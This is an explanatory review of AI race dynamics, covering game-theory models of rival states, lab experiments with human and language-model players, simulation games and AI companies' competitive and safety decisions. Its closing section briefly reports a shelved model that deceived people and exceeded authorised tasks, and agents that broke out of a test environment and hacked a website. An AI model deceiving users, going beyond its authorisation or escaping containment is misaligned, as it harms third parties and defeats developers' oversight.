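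Better safety research can also backfire. In another example, with fairly low enmity, both countries always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent the laggard holds back, and above 20 per cent the leader does too. An advance that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could make a disaster more likely, because both countries would stop holding back. Stafford and colleagues apply this to autonomous weapons, which governments that have held back for fear of horrific mistakes might deploy after a partial improvement. If enmity is high, however, countries may already be using their riskiest versions, so making those safer reduces the danger.

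In this model, more enmity never lowers the risk, but the effects of better safety and a narrower gap depend on the circumstances. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that outsiders might do more good by building trust between the rivals than by helping one of them catch up or pull ahead. When the model has several stable outcomes, they report the safest one, so countries that coordinate badly could do worse than these results indicate.

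### When it helps to know a rival's strength

Stafford and colleagues assume that each country can see how much the other knows. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that kind of knowledge could make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this depends on how much luck is involved. They define a country's performance, k, as its capability minus the safety level it chooses, and give the first country this chance of winning:

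1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the race's decisiveness. If m is 0, each side is equally likely to win. A side with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 62 per cent of the time when m is 5 and 88 per cent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the earlier model.

When countries learn that one is far ahead, they compete less, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. If they learn instead that they are evenly matched, both may cut safety to get ahead. This second effect is stronger in a decisive race, where even a small cut in safety can decide who wins. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness about both countries' capabilities is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6, and more dangerous when m is above it. Whatever m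 is, the race is at least as safe if countries don't know their own strength either.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think races become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the US government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it invested heavily. If AI follows the same course, openness about capabilities will become more dangerous as success gets closer. Exaggerated claims that success is close could also be dangerous, by persuading governments that cutting corners will win the race.

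Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of secrecy with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about missile production that he never demonstrated. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and no neighbour raced to match it. But openness between close rivals can also start a race. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, showed Americans how advanced the Soviet programme was, and they launched their own four months later. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations. The missile race was also largely about building more missiles, not about deploying a technology before it was safe.

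As with companies, knowing a rival's strength is more useful when each side can respond to what it learns. Two countries without an agreement could start racing much faster if they learn they are evenly matched, while regular inspections could help keep an existing agreement in place.

### The case for a pause out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a country can serve its own interests by pausing work on superintelligence, contrary to critics of a moratorium, who often say that no country would keep to one because each does better by racing. In the paper's model, two countries each race or pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced, a figure Roussel and colleagues draw from surveys of experts, and zero if the winner paused.

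If both countries do the same, the more capable one wins with probability P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about how to build superintelligence, or whether anyone can. A country that races while its rival pauses raises its own chance from P to:

P / (P + (1 − P)e^(−B))

B, the boost from racing, equals the safety given up divided by σ. If the racer gives up 0.15 of safety and σ is 0.1, B is 1.5. For equal rivals, P is 0.5, and e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, so the racer's chance becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.22), or about 82 per cent.

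Whether that is worth having depends on the payoffs. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C to both countries. W is the winner's advantage. When it is 1, the loser gets nothing, and equal rivals get these average payoffs:

| Cost of catastrophe, C | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Racing only |
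| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Racing or pausing |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pausing only |

C is how much worse a country considers catastrophe than defeat, divided by how much worse it considers defeat than victory. A joint pause becomes stable when C passes about 1.6. Above about 8.9, a country pauses even if its rival races. If a government regards defeat as no better than extinction, C is 0 and the government races.

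Both cutoffs fall if the loser keeps something. If a safe loss is worth 0.3, they are about 0.8 and 5.9. The disaster risk has a less simple effect, because in this model a more dangerous race is also faster. If racing carries a 30 per cent risk, the boost doubles to 3. A joint pause is then stable once C passes 0.6, but a country won't pause alone until C passes about 21, because a racing rival would almost certainly beat it. At a risk of 5 per cent, the two cutoffs are about 2.9 and 5.2.

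When the countries are unequal, the leader may pause while the laggard races. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader still pauses while the laggard races to raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. This laggard is much like the desperate one that Stafford and colleagues describe. A pause by the leading country may therefore not be enough.

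Roussel and colleagues concede that there seems to be limited room for a moratorium now, but argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite public warnings by researchers, polls, and the AI safety institutes that several governments set up from 2023. This evidence suggests concern, but it doesn't show that any government puts C above 1.6, and much of it is more than two years old. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's more recent view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

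The pause in this model may also be more attractive than a real one. In the model, someone always builds superintelligence eventually, and a country that has paused always builds it safely. If a real pause only reduced the danger, or delayed the benefits for decades, it would be worth less than the 0.50 in the table.

### The assumptions and facts that matter most

| | Whose haste can cause a disaster | The choice | Effect of a costlier disaster |
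|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Either country's, whoever wins | Accelerate or not, once or in rounds | Joint restraint becomes stable |
| Tan | That of the country that deploys | Deploy, or let the rival do so | None, if both are equally safe |
| Stafford and colleagues | That of any country that deploys | Wait or deploy, over many periods | The risk falls or stays the same |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The winner's, in the basic version | A level of safety, once | The risk falls or stays the same |
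| Roussel and colleagues | The winner's | Race or pause, once | A joint pause becomes stable, then a lone one |

The first column matters most to a country thinking of holding back alone. In the moratorium model, a country that pauses while an equal rival races cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent, because the pausing country sometimes wins anyway. In the RAND model, holding back alone achieves nothing, because the rival's haste is enough to endanger both. The RAND assumption is more realistic if the losing side in a real race could also release a dangerous system.

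How much the loser of a race would lose is also disputed. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that superintelligence could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving the rival without a nuclear deterrent. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and others who expect spies to erase any lead. If these sceptics are right, B is close to A in the RAND model and W is small in the moratorium model, so even a moderate danger makes joint restraint stable.

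The models also require an estimate of the danger, but governments will act on their own beliefs about it. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries hold the same view of the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them underestimate the danger of losing control. It might also make them underestimate the prize for winning the race.

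Tan's result depends on what the rival intends. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and Abraham and colleagues note signs that it cares more about deploying AI widely. If that is right, an American sprint meant to beat China could prompt it to start racing. If China is already racing and would not stop, American restraint is much harder to justify.

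Governments can't easily tell whether a rival has slowed down, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. Without that knowledge, a government can't make its own restraint conditional on its rival's, so it loses the benefit of repeated play in the RAND model.

None of these models lets a country attack its rival to stop it from winning. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would start a war over AI that still looked harmless, but think one might risk war if the other side's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. The models also treat each country as a single player with steady aims. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years, and may prefer a policy that brings benefits before the next one.

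## Experiments and simulation games

The economic and military models describe what players would do if each pursued its own interests and reasoned well. Researchers have also had people play games involving a race or a shared danger to see how they actually behave. In most of these experiments, players earned a few pounds or euros based on their choices. In one long-running game, participants played governments and AI companies.

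### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and told each to act as a company racing for technological supremacy. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe move took a player one step forward, and an Unsafe move took them one and a half. An Unsafe move also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a Safe move. Both players then saw the two moves and how far each player had advanced.

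The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which would be the last. Whoever had taken more steps by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. In the 60 per cent version, a winner who had gone Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. A loser always kept their small earnings from each round.

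Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected each person's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that person played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players played Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both risk levels.

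The researchers later added the 10 per cent version, in which the figure was 64 per cent. That is weak evidence that a lower risk makes people more reckless, because the researchers ran the versions at different times with different mixes of players. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the players in the 10 per cent version but 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. After allowing for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, Fernández Domingos and Han found no statistically significant difference between the versions.

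The size of the prize may explain why a maximum of 90 per cent deterred people no more than a maximum of 60 per cent did. The table shows average earnings in points from a nine-round race, the average length under these rules.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against an always Safe rival | Unsafe moves by real players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
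| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

A single Unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who always played Safe, and even in the most dangerous version of the game it carried only a 10 per cent risk of a setback. But if both players kept trying to get ahead this way, they could end up with 27 or 7 points each instead of 59. The version with a maximum risk of 10 per cent posed no such dilemma, because two reckless players earned slightly more than two careful ones.

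### Copying a rival and falling behind

The claim in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers ran after their predictions failed. They used 2,888 decisions by 338 people to estimate how various circumstances changed the odds of an Unsafe move (the chance of an Unsafe move divided by the chance of a Safe one).

Players were more likely to go Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For a player who had just played Safe and was roughly level, the odds of going Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move (coefficient 0.61), enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 65 per cent. A result this strong would be very unlikely if rivals' moves made no difference (p = 0.002).

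The evidence about falling behind is much weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead had a coefficient of −0.30 (p = 0.048). If a level player had a 50 per cent chance of going Unsafe, a player one step behind would have about a 57 per cent chance. When Fernández Domingos and Han left each player's opening move out of the analysis, the coefficient shrank to −0.24 and lost statistical significance. The estimate also applies only when both players had just played Safe. For a player who had just gone Unsafe against a Safe rival, the coefficients add up to +0.17, so players who were further ahead were, if anything, more likely to go Unsafe. A simpler analysis that averages over all these situations also gives a small positive number.

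Even the evidence for copying depends on the method. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a different analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe move is 0.28 (p = 0.057), less than half as large as in the other analysis. Its clearest effect is that players who had just gone Unsafe were less likely to do it again. They also warn that none of these coefficients establishes causation, because each move depends on everything both players did before it.

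The experiment suggests that people who are already competing respond to a rival's carelessness with their own. It can't show that competition itself made people reckless, because it had no comparison group of players who developed the technology without a rival.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the rate of Unsafe choices was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano and 73 to 83 per cent for the three Gemini models. Humans chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in the same rounds.

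GPT-5.4-nano was therefore close to the human average, but it didn't play like a person. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them. Claude Opus 5 used only two. It chose Unsafe on nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and on almost none when it was 90 per cent, so it responded to risk far more sharply than people did.

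In theory, players should respond sharply to the level of risk. Fernández Domingos and Han had simulated players who follow one of four rules: always play Safe, always play Unsafe, open with Safe and then copy the rival's last move, or open with Unsafe and then copy. Pham and colleagues calculate that if these players readily switch to whichever rule earns more, 99 per cent of moves are Unsafe at the lowest risk, 98 per cent at the middle one and 2 per cent at the highest. The simulation comes close to the behaviour of real players only if the simulated players hardly respond to their earnings.

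The models' behaviour also depended heavily on the instructions. When Pham and colleagues changed a company's imaginary executive from very cautious to very fond of risk, the share of Unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's attitude to risk, measured before the race, made almost no difference to how they played.

A model can also choose moves without being able to predict what they will do. Pham and colleagues tested another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 per cent of those about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 per cent of those about expected earnings. Its play could change when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with letters, although the game was the same. Anyone using language models to stand in for company heads could therefore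 get a careful race or a reckless one, depending on the model and the wording of the prompt.

Pham and colleagues also ran larger races, with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither shows a steady trend, and the payoffs changed along with the number of players, so these races do little to settle the economists' disagreement about whether extra rivals add to the danger.

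### When the whole group can lose everything

Climate researchers have built games in which everyone suffers if the group does too little, whereas a careless winner in the race game harmed nobody else. In the best-known of them, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues published in 2008, six students each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, each student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they all risked losing their remaining money.

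Milinski and colleagues set that risk at 90, 50 or 10 per cent and ran ten groups at each level. The table compares what a player keeps after paying a fair share of €20 with what a player who pays nothing keeps on average if the group misses the target.

| Risk of losing everything | Pay a fair share and reach the target | Pay nothing and miss it | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
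| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

People cooperated more when the danger was greater, as most of the models of racing would predict. But half the groups failed even when failure meant they would almost certainly lose everything.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) got much better results by letting players communicate in a limited way. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy and contribute up to ten chips costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

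Eight of the ten groups that knew both the target and the size of the loss from a catastrophe reached the target. In another ten groups, players knew the target but not the size of the loss, which a spinning wheel would set between €10 and €20. All ten reached the target, so not knowing how bad the catastrophe would be did not reduce cooperation.

When groups knew only that a wheel would set the target for avoiding catastrophe somewhere from 100 to 200 chips, they contributed an average of 77, about half as much as when they knew the target. Groups that knew neither the target nor the size of the loss contributed an average of 80. Of the 20 groups in these two conditions, 16 contributed so little that catastrophe was certain. The other four reduced its chance only to between 80 and 93 per cent, and all four missed the target the wheel set.

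A known target creates an assurance game, but a very uncertain one turns it back into a prisoner's dilemma because one player's chips then make much less difference. If the target is 150 and the other nine players each contribute 15, the last player can prevent a €15 loss by contributing 15 too, at a cost of €6. If the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip above 100 lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to each player, or 20 cents with the chip's ordinary return. The group therefore gains €2 from a chip that costs €1, but the player who contributes it gets back only 20 cents.

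Players were also more likely to keep their pledges when they knew the target. In that case, 98 per cent contributed at least as much as they had pledged, and in each of the two groups that failed, one player had broken a pledge. When players didn't know the target, at least three quarters contributed less than they had pledged, even though they had proposed higher targets for the group.

A little uncertainty doesn't necessarily have this effect. With the same costs and losses, the last expensive chip is still worth buying if the range of possible targets is no wider than about 16 chips, because each chip then lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 6 percentage points. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested the prediction that cooperation should succeed when the range is narrower than such a limit and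 fail when it is wider. Groups almost always ended in catastrophe when the range was wide and did much better when it was narrow. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when they know there is a danger point, even if they don't know exactly where, than when they face only gradual harm.

### Why shared danger can produce more restraint

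In the AI race, being careful made a player less likely to win, and it protected only that player, and only if they won. A careful player who lost didn't get the prize even if the winner then had a setback. In the climate games, a contribution helped to protect everyone, including the person who made it. When the target was known, each player could see that their own contribution might decide whether the group survived.

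The climate games also had no prize for beating the others, though a player who contributed less kept a little more money. In the race, almost all the money went to whoever was in front, so one player's restraint made it easier for the other to win.

Communication probably mattered too. Barrett and Dannenberg's students could propose a target and make pledges, while Milinski's could not, and players in the AI race game could only observe each other's moves. They also didn't know when their game would end. *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (2020) describes a version of Milinski's game with an uncertain ending and no mention of climate. The uncertainty made players more likely to match what others had given, so it may also explain some of the copying in the AI race game.

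Because the games differ in many ways, comparing them can't show which difference matters most. An experiment that kept the race and its prize, but made one player's setback ruin both players, would be closer to what people fear from AI. Shared ruin might not slow such a race. In Tan's model of two states, a larger catastrophe deters neither state if each is sure the other will go ahead. And if nobody knows how capable an AI must be before it becomes dangerous, players might behave like the students who had to guess the target.

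### Acting as governments and AI companies

The people in these experiments made their choices alone, within minutes, for a few pounds or euros. Company directors take advice and answer to investors, and ministers answer to voters. Their stakes are also much larger, which could make them more careful or more eager to win. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how changing the rules changes behaviour than of how often a real board would cut corners.

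Role-playing games include more of the politics but give researchers less control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams: the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn represents two years, in which a team chooses up to two policies and decides what AI research to do, openly or in secret. A facilitator judges the results, often by rolling dice. The research can eventually lead to AI that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

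Most sessions had eight to 12 players. In ten of the 43 sessions, more than half the players already worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 more than half were training to do so. The players in four sessions were employees of AI companies. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Most of the others were in Britain or the United States, and none was in China, so the people who played the Chinese government were mostly guessing at how it would behave.

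The companies usually raced. Their players talked to governments about safety, then put most of their research into more capable AI and left safety until the end. Governments mostly reacted to problems after they appeared. Teams stole one another's research in nearly every session, and several teams often reached the most advanced AI together on the last turn. In quite a few sessions, the side that was behind launched a cyber or military attack to stop the leader. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say running the game made them much more worried about a war over AI.

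In almost every session, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns. No team ever chose to wait, even though many players knew about the dangers. But the setting made waiting unattractive. Sessions averaged less than five hours, and a team that waited on the last turn had no later turn in which to benefit. Players were also trying to win, and to act as they thought a company or government would. Their choices may be better evidence of what well-informed people expect AI companies to do than of what the companies would actually do.

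The designers also built some of these results into the game by writing rules that made companies race ahead unless governments acted early. The same people ran the sessions, judged what each policy achieved and wrote the analysis. They wrote it partly from memory, with detailed notes on only 17 of the 43 sessions, and rarely say exactly how many sessions followed a given pattern. The analysis is most useful as a list of ways a race could go wrong, but it can't show how likely each one is.

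In the handful of sessions where cooperation succeeded, players usually recognised the danger early and spent years of game time building trust before negotiating a treaty with thorough inspections. Talks that began when one side was about to win mostly failed. It also helped if teams paused before reaching the most advanced AI, while there was still time to check that it was safe, and if governments took control of their companies or partnered with them.

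Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a treaty also had to guarantee that each country could keep its own form of government. Without that guarantee, the lagging country saw the other's success as a threat to its existence and had a reason to attack, even if the leading country's AI was safe.

Treaties still often broke down. After teams signed one, the facilitator could ask each team privately whether it would comply. The more work the teams had put into inspections, the harder the facilitator made it to cheat. Usually at least one team with a large research programme cheated. Even when no team did, the facilitator typically rolled dice to decide the ending, because a treaty can give researchers time to make AI safe but can't guarantee that they will succeed.

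## What AI companies have done under competition

In a simulation game, the facilitator decides how much a delay hurts a company, but in reality that depends on investors, lenders and customers, who have a great deal of money at stake in 2026.

### The money at stake

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects between July and September 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Much of that money went on data centres and chips for AI. All four companies now expect to spend more this year than they had forecast in January.

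| | January forecast for 2026 | October forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn |
| Google | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (an estimate) | $170bn |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–740bn |

Microsoft's forecast had reached $175 billion by July. The company then cut the forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

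*Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that AI spending by the five largest technology companies exceeds what their operations earn. They increasingly borrow or sell shares to make up the difference, according to the Ukrainian news report *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (InternetUA, 2026). Investors don't simply reward whoever spends the most. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost $500 billion in market value after it confirmed its spending plans in October and reported its slowest advertising growth in five quarters.

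The financial rewards for AI companies can be large. Anthropic took in $376 million in the first three months of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 its quarterly revenue had reached $11.6 billion (Parekh, *AI*, 2026), and in the third it was $16.8 billion. In November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history. The previous record was the $75 billion raised in June by SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI is still privately owned and may go public next year.

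The same accounts suggest that a lead doesn't last long. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter but grew by only 45 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to customers who disliked several of its new models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If so, a company loses sales within months of falling behind, and even a leader's sales aren't secure for much longer. This gives companies a strong reason to hurry with the next model, but it is much weaker evidence that being ahead brings the lasting advantage that makes the prisoner's dilemma so hard to escape.

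The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

The heads of Microsoft and Amazon have both said they are content for others to lead at the frontier (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). But both companies own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they profit from the race even if they don't compete, and both still have teams trying to build frontier models.

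### Why waiting is expensive

Anthropic has promised to spend about $800 billion on compute, which is nearly twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It must pay at least $276.2 billion of that to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), although it pays only as they deliver the capacity. Its customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, as *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out.

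When costs are fixed, a small loss of sales causes a large loss of profit. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion. Had all its costs been fixed, a fall in revenue of just over 8 per cent would have eliminated that profit. Some costs fall with sales, so revenue could have fallen further than that, but a company that can't return unused chips still has a strong reason to keep customers from switching to a rival's newer model.

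Debt adds to the pressure. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an arrangement in which Anthropic pays chip rent with notes whose 9 per cent interest compounds instead of being due in cash. On the full $42 billion, interest would be almost $3.8 billion in the first year, or about $440 million every six weeks, whether or not Anthropic had a new model to sell. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so a year of weak sales could cost Anthropic funding as well.

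No one charges AI companies for the risk they create. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI and said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident (both quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

These pressures have limits, though. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so a few slow months would not have bankrupted it. It needs sales to pay its bills, but slowing research doesn't necessarily reduce sales. A company that postpones a training run can use the chips to serve customers in the meantime, and may even earn more for a while.

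Anthropic's new shareholders cannot easily sack managers who go too slowly. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company generally chooses a majority of the board. The law also requires the company to balance its shareholders' profits against the public benefit. Shareholders can still sell, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and to pay staff in shares. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that AI stocks fell in September after Amodei, Altman and other company heads called for slower development. Altman said the same weekend that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own share sale.

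### Earlier launches and shorter tests

OpenAI has been fairly open about speeding up in response to competitors. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a much lower price, Altman wrote online that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini within the week, but it had already promised that model for around the end of January.

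Something similar happened in December 2025, just after Google released Gemini 3. Altman declared a "code red" and told staff in a memo to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. The Verge reported that OpenAI then moved up the launch of GPT-5.2, which had been planned for later in the month. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said that the memo had helped but was not the reason for the date. Competition clearly affected what managers wanted in both cases, but it is harder to tell how many days it took off the schedule, or whether any of those days would have been used for safety work.

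OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In the Washington Post article *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it "failed" its first test*, Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024) reported that staff squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week, and that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said the launch was stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

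Criddle (2025), in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months. People who knew about the testing blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months, so a few days of testing would presumably have missed them.

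OpenAI said testing took less time because it had automated many of its tests and become more efficient. That could be true, and the number of days is a poor measure if a computer now does in an hour what used to take a person a week. But automated tests mostly look for dangers that somebody has already thought of. Most of the critics were also anonymous, and all this evidence concerns one company. A better study of whether rivalry shortens testing would compare launches that faced a rival's deadline with launches that didn't, at several companies, and count what testers found after release, but outsiders don't have the records to do that.

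### Policies that allow for a careless rival

Leading AI companies publish policies that set out which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what safeguards each capability requires. Some of these policies state what happens if a competitor does not take similar precautions.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the reduction publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

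Anthropic had a similar clause in its Responsible Scaling Policy. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives the clause some credit for being conditional and open, but points out that it relaxes a commitment without reducing the harm. In February 2026 Anthropic went further. Version 3 of the policy dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were in place, and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company's other reasons included the difficulty of measuring whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and a political climate hostile to regulation.

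There is a reasonable argument for such clauses when the danger depends only on the least restricted AI, as in Polborn's model. If a rival has already released a system that can help people build weapons, a careful company that holds back a similar one loses business and protects hardly anyone. The argument fails for dangers that add up. If each company's system has its own chance of escaping control, a second careless company increases the total risk.

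Two cautious companies could also lead each other to relax their safeguards, since each may have an exaggerated idea of what the other is doing and each would judge for itself whether the conditions for relaxing them applied. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards above its rival's level helps, but if that level is very low, OpenAI could keep the promise with weak safeguards.

These clauses, which reserve a company's right to lower its safeguards, are the clearest sign from this period that competition shapes safety decisions, because the companies named competition as the reason in writing. The clauses don't show how often this happens, since a company that reserves the right may not have used it.

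### Models held back

Companies have also held back products they could have sold. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Mythos Preview, had found many previously unknown security flaws in software, and decided not to release it publicly. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) cites this as proof that such security risks are no longer hypothetical. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so they could fix their software first. In June it began general sales of Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

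Competition may have made this restraint easier than it looks. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), judged that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. A company with that lead can wait two months without a rival taking its place, much as the leader in some of the models of states can be more cautious when the gap is wide. It may also gain from waiting, because news that a model is too dangerous to sell is very good advertising. Still, plenty of customers would have paid for hacking ability, and the harm would have fallen largely on other people, so Mythos was a harder test of a company's restraint than a model that simply works badly.

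In August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing development of some models while it dealt with possible misalignment, or behaviour that a system's developers don't intend. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Part of the problem was that the model worked badly, since according to the Wall Street Journal it had trouble keeping to tasks it was authorised to do, as well as deceiving people more.

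OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back as well as a moral one, because businesses don't want an AI agent with access to their files to lie or exceed its instructions. Over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also broken out of a contained test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A second similar incident could have driven away customers and led to regulation. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so OpenAI was without a new model for perhaps a month or two.

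The decision is still welcome, but it was an easy one because customers and the public wanted the same thing. It is therefore limited evidence of how a company would act when they want different things.

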